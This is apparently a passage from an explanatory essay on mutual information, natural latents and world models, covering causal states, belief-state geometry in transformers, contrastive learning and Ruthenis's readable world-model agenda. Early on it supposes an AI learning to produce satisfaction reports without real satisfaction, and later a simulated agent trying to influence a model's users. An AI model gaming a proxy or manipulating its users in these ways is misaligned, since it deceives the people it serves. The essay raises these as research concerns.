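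The theory partly answers this, because a system needs only a reason to predict people, not a human mind, to have a concept of what a person values. If someone's values can be recovered from either their words or their actions, and those values explain why the two go together, then any model that predicts one from the other must contain enough information to recover the values. Whether values meet these conditions is an empirical question, and people whose words and actions conflict are evidence that they don't.

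Even a natural latent that meets these conditions can be a poor target for an AI system. Suppose that in all the data, people report being satisfied exactly when they are satisfied. The report and the satisfaction are then statistically identical, so every test based on mutual information treats them as one concept. A system that pursues this concept might learn to produce the reports without the satisfaction, and the data that defined the concept contain no case that distinguishes the two.

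## Mutual information as a basis for world models

People who interpret a trained network look for shared summaries inside it. One can also start from the prediction task and work out what any good predictor must store. If the past is everything observed so far and the future is everything still to come, a world model is a summary of the past that a predictor stores to predict the future.

### Causal states

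Physicists developed computational mechanics to study prediction in chaotic systems. The theory groups together all pasts that lead to the same probabilities for every possible future, and each group is a causal state. The causal state is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future, which is exactly what a perfect predictor needs.

*Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) compares excess entropy with statistical complexity. The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between past and future, also called "predictive information" (*Computational Mechanics*). The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states, which is the least entropy that a perfect predictor's states can have.

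The golden mean process shows how far apart the two can be. It is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which 0 never occurs twice running, and after a 1 the next symbol is a fair coin toss. Only the last symbol matters for the forecast, so there are two causal states, "after a 1" and "after a 0". In the long run a third of the symbols are 0s, which gives

C = H₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

For E, only the last symbol of the past and the first symbol of the future matter. The possible pairs are 11, 10 and 01, each with probability 1/3, so

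E = 0.918 + 0.918 − log₂ 3 = 0.252 bits

A perfect predictor therefore stores 0.918 bits to convey 0.252 bits about the future. It has to know which of two forecasts to make, but the forecasts overlap, since both allow a 1. Someone who sees only the future can tell that the last symbol was a 1 if the future begins with 0. If it begins with 1, which happens two times in three, the last symbol is equally likely to have been either. That leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the causal state, exactly the difference between C and E. Ellison and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

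C = E + H(causal state | future)

The last term is the causal state's redundancy error from the future, and its other errors are zero. The causal state is therefore an exact natural latent of past and future only when C equals E. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives examples of both kinds:

| Process | E in bits | C in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a biased coin | 0 | 0 |
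| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean process | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.918 |

In the even process, every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. The past shows whether the current run is odd or even so far, and so does the future, because the remaining 1s in the run must make its total length even.

The golden mean process also has a mediating summary smaller than its causal state. Let Λ record either "the last symbol was 1" or "the next symbol is 1", with a coin flip to choose when both are true. Past and future are independent given Λ. The information Λ holds about them, only 0.667 bits, is their Wyner common information. But computing Λ requires seeing the next symbol, so it is useless for prediction.

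Natural language is harder to fit into a fixed memory. Ellison and colleagues cite an estimate that the excess entropy of text grows with the square root of its length, so a text four times as long carries twice as much information from past to future. If this growth continues, any model with a fixed memory must eventually drop some of that information, and choosing what to drop becomes an information bottleneck problem.

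### Belief states

The last symbol is rarely enough to identify the state of a process. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each change, and an observer sees only the symbols. The observer can keep a probability for each hidden state, known as a belief state, and update it by Bayes' rule. If η is the row of current probabilities and T(x) is the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief state is

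η′ = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x))

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each position a probability of 1/3. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether the observer has seen nothing, "10" or "01". But the symbol after that is a 1 with probability 1/2 if the observer has seen nothing, 3/4 after "10" and zero after "01". A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next symbol could merge the three cases, but one that tracked the belief state would keep them apart.

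Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict such processes. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states are points that form a fractal within a triangle. Storing a belief state exactly would take infinitely many bits. However, the past and future share at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, because they are independent given the hidden state.

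They looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A linear map from the 64 numbers after the last layer to the belief states closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

A second process repeatedly produced two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. For this process, the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol forecasts accounted for 31%. The network had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next symbol.

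Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism handles all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a small transformer still arrives at the belief states. Attention computes a separate correction from each earlier symbol, as if the others were absent, and adds the corrections together. In one version of Mess3, a symbol's weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back, so a symbol five steps further back has about 5% of the weight. The sums form a different fractal from the belief states, and the next stage of the network converts them into those states.

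### Several beliefs at once

A joint belief state for a world with many independent parts would be enormous. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single symbol, so that nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent given the observed symbols, the separate beliefs lose no information.

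After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, compared with 135 for a joint belief. Each process had its own two-dimensional region of the activations, nearly at right angles to the others.

The team then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become dependent, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. This suggests that they are biased toward separate summaries even where a joint one predicts better, though the networks were small and the data artificial.

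*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. If each agent has three internal states and the second can take three actions, a joint belief needs 26 dimensions, while two separate beliefs need 10 in total. Linear probes recovered both agents' belief states from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. The network's forecast then moved about 98% of the way from the original to the correct forecast for the new belief, so the network was using that belief to make its forecast. Such replacements did not work well for some other processes. Merging symbols into coarser categories could destroy the advantage of separate beliefs.

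Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback with each other, so such a description is not evidence that the world contains two agents. The description is useful when it makes the belief state smaller.

### Belief states in large language models

The networks in these experiments had been trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer the process from the sequence alone, without further training.

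For each sequence, Balcells and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. In the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes. If the errors were Gaussian, these values would correspond to 1.3 to 3.3 bits per dimension of the belief state, but the belief states are far from Gaussian.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of the processes a probe also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before, or on none at all. The genuine sequences usually gave a higher R², by roughly the amount the theory predicted. For about half of the processes, belief states also contained information that a linear map could not recover from the next-symbol probabilities.

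Replacing the belief state in the last third of the layers moved the models' forecasts toward the ones the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs did not. But every belief state includes a forecast of the next symbol, and that component alone could explain the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

The models were also imperfect predictors. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 symbols. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, often did no better than one that uses only the last symbol.

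### Mutual information as a training objective

The transformers above learned their summaries by predicting symbols. In contrastive predictive coding, which Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, mutual information is itself the training objective:

1. An encoder turns each short stretch of data, such as a fraction of a second of speech, into a list of numbers.
2. A second network summarises the lists so far.
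3. From this summary, the system has to pick out the true list for a later stretch from among lists taken from elsewhere.

The score for this task is the InfoNCE bound on the mutual information between the summary and the later stretch. The system does not have to reconstruct the sound wave, so it can ignore detail that doesn't help it recognise the later stretch.

Later methods used different pairs. SimCLR (2020) pairs two distorted copies of the same photograph, and CLIP (2021) pairs a photograph with its caption. The choice of pairs determines what information the two sides share, and so what information the network is trained to keep.

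Very different summaries can maximise mutual information, because a full copy of the data, or a reversibly scrambled one, scores as high as the shared information alone. Tschannen and colleagues showed the practical effect in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They paired the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, and judged each representation by how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from it. Some of their encoders were reversible by design, so the true mutual information was at its maximum throughout training, but the representations still improved. They could also make the representations worse than the raw pixels by training reversible encoders to make the digits harder to classify.

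Tschannen and colleagues then varied the function that scores candidate pairs. A more flexible function can give a tighter bound on the mutual information, but simpler functions often led to better representations. They concluded that these methods' success depends heavily on the design of the encoder and the scoring function, and that mutual information alone cannot explain it. In terms of usable information, a simple scoring function rewards information that a simple predictor can extract.

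The objective can also reward the wrong information. Suppose every recording in a speech collection has its own faint background hum. If 256 candidates each come from a different recording, an encoder can reach InfoNCE's ceiling of 8 bits by identifying the hum, without representing any of the words.

### Maps for planning

A robot that already has a detailed map faces a smaller version of the problem. It can plan faster on a coarser map, but that map must still support its decisions. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) applies the information bottleneck to maps made of squares that can each be split into four smaller ones. X is the smallest square in which something lies, Y is what matters to the robot, such as whether that square is blocked, and the summary Λ is the square on the coarser map that contains X.

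Suppose a map has 16 equally likely cells. All four cells in the top left quarter are blocked, two in the bottom right quarter are blocked, and the rest are clear.

| Map | I(X;Λ) in bits | I(Λ;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 0 | 0 |
| Four quarters | 2 | 0.704 |
| Four quarters, with the bottom right one split | 2.5 | 0.954 |
| All 16 cells | 4 | 0.954 |

The third map has seven squares and gives the robot as much information about obstacles as the full map. Splitting the bottom right quarter uses another half a bit and adds a quarter of a bit of information about obstacles, while splitting any other quarter adds none.

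One can choose a map by setting the trade-off parameter β, as in the ordinary bottleneck, or by requiring a minimum amount of relevant information and taking the most compressed map that provides it. Larsson and colleagues study how the two approaches are related, because a fast search method exists for the first, but a robot's specifications usually state a required minimum.

If the robot in the example needs 0.7 bits about obstacles, the four quarters are the simplest map that provides them. But no value of β produces that map, because the best map changes directly from one square to the seven-square map at a β of about 2.6. Both methods also need the detailed map and its probabilities in advance, so they simplify an existing world model.

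### A readable world model

In *Research Agenda* (2025), AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a process that takes in a large, varied dataset and outputs a world model built entirely from abstractions, in symbols that people can read. The model would have no goals of its own. He hopes it would contain enough knowledge to solve the alignment problem or enhance human intelligence, without anyone having to build a superintelligent agent first.

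Ruthenis starts from the observation that people understand complicated things in pieces, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. Since each step has to fit in limited working memory, he infers that the world itself divides into simple steps. A model could then be a hierarchy in which each higher variable holds exactly what the variables below it share, and no bit appears twice. He expects this hierarchy to be the shortest lossless description of the data, so a strong enough compression method would find it.

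To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. If the best language for describing the world is unfamiliar, the process would have to define it in Python first. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that a person could follow from one term to the next.

The project has three subproblems:

- Abstraction-learning is finding the higher variable when the lower ones are given. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
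- "Truesight" is recognising a known abstraction when it moves to other variables. The example in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* is a glider, a small pattern that drifts diagonally across the grid of Conway's Game of Life, so that no fixed set of cells contains it.
- Dataset-assembly is cutting raw data into comparable samples. Learning an abstraction requires many samples of the same variables, but finding those samples requires knowing the abstraction. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis says he has not yet done much work on this.

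Current theory is not enough to solve even the first subproblem, which is to split every group of variables into unique, redundant and synergistic variables. Ruthenis needs a version of partial information decomposition that produces these variables, not just the amount of each kind of information. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the amounts, and a little noise can destroy exact redundancy.

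The link between compression and readable structure is doubtful too. The shortest description of a long Game of Life history may be the starting grid and the rules, with no mention of gliders. Random disturbances could make higher-level patterns worth describing, but that depends on the data. The shortest description may also be hard to read one piece at a time, which is the problem that condensation addresses.

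One reader of *Research Agenda* objected that the plan requires a revolution in program induction, the search for programs that explain data, and asked which new result would make that possible. Researchers in that field already combine neural networks with hierarchical representations. Ruthenis replied that a different line of theory can make a hard problem easy, as the car made fast travel easy, but he kept his specific reasons private.

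Another reader objected that a model needs goals to decide what to study, because there is no end to what it could learn about the wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis would let people choose the data. He also thinks a model can store concepts separately and combine them on request, as people do when someone mentions a triangular light bulb. His reply is more convincing about combining known concepts than about choosing which experiments to run.

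A third objection concerns safety. Agents shape much of the world, so an accurate model would have to include them, and a simulated agent might try to influence the model's users. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data, for example by modelling only physics and biology. The reader who raised the objection replied that people also choose which physical and biological observations to record. A fourth reader worried that developers could attach the finished model to a system that pursues goals. Ruthenis accepts this risk and would share the sensitive algorithms only with people he trusts.

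The last objection relies on Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people can use it because they look up one article at a time. The theorem allows for a complex model that people can read one part at a time, but it gives no reason to expect a search to find one. In his funding application, Ruthenis lists as a main risk that no easily specified training or search process recovers a readable model.

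### When predictions change

A world model changes its predictions as it learns, but people still want to say that some of its concepts stayed the same. One commenter on *Research Agenda* gave the example of water. The discovery that water is H2O changed what chemists predicted, so it violated the translation theorem's assumption that both models assign the same probabilities. The commenter expects a finished theory of abstraction to need a weaker notion of when two concepts are the same.

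A simplified version shows how much of the present theory still holds. Suppose a chemist measures a liquid's boiling point and freezing point, and each test reveals W, a fair bit that records whether the liquid is water. A third test checks whether a current passed through the liquid releases hydrogen and oxygen in a two-to-one ratio. The chemist at first expects the result to be a fair coin toss independent of the other tests, but then learns that it is positive exactly when the liquid is water.

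The mutual information between W and the third test rises from zero to 1 bit. But the probabilities for the first two tests stay the same, so W is still their natural latent, and any variable in the new theory that explains their dependence must determine W. In this sense the concept is the same, although it now also helps predict the third test.

Jade is a different case, because it turned out to be two minerals with different densities and chemical compositions. Suppose half the stones in a collection are jade, split equally between the two minerals, and the rest are all of one other kind. Either density or composition is still enough to tell whether a stone is jade, so any mediator in the new theory determines the old concept. But the old concept leaves an average of half a bit of their dependence unexplained, because a full bit is missing for the half of the stones that are jade. "Jade"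 remains as a coarser category, and the new natural latent adds the distinction between the minerals.

Both concepts survive because they stay redundant under the new probabilities, unlike the supposed disease whose two symptoms rarely occur together.

The same commenter suggested looking for concepts that many hypotheses about the world have in common. A strawberry is a useful concept in most worlds a person might be in, so the concept should stay fixed while evidence changes the probabilities of those worlds. Ruthenis objected that people don't compare detailed hypotheses and extract what they share. He thought people start with a general hypothesis, such as that there are trees, and use its concepts in more specific hypotheses, such as how many trees a forest has. The commenter agreed that people work this way, but thought that comparing detailed hypotheses would lead to the same concepts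 and might avoid the dataset-assembly problem.

The earlier result about mixtures supports part of the suggestion. Evidence changes the weights of the hypotheses, so a summary with small errors for every weighting remains a good natural latent whatever evidence arrives. The result covers only hypotheses in the mixture from the start. For example, before anyone had the idea of a molecule, no weighting of the existing theories of water included H2O.
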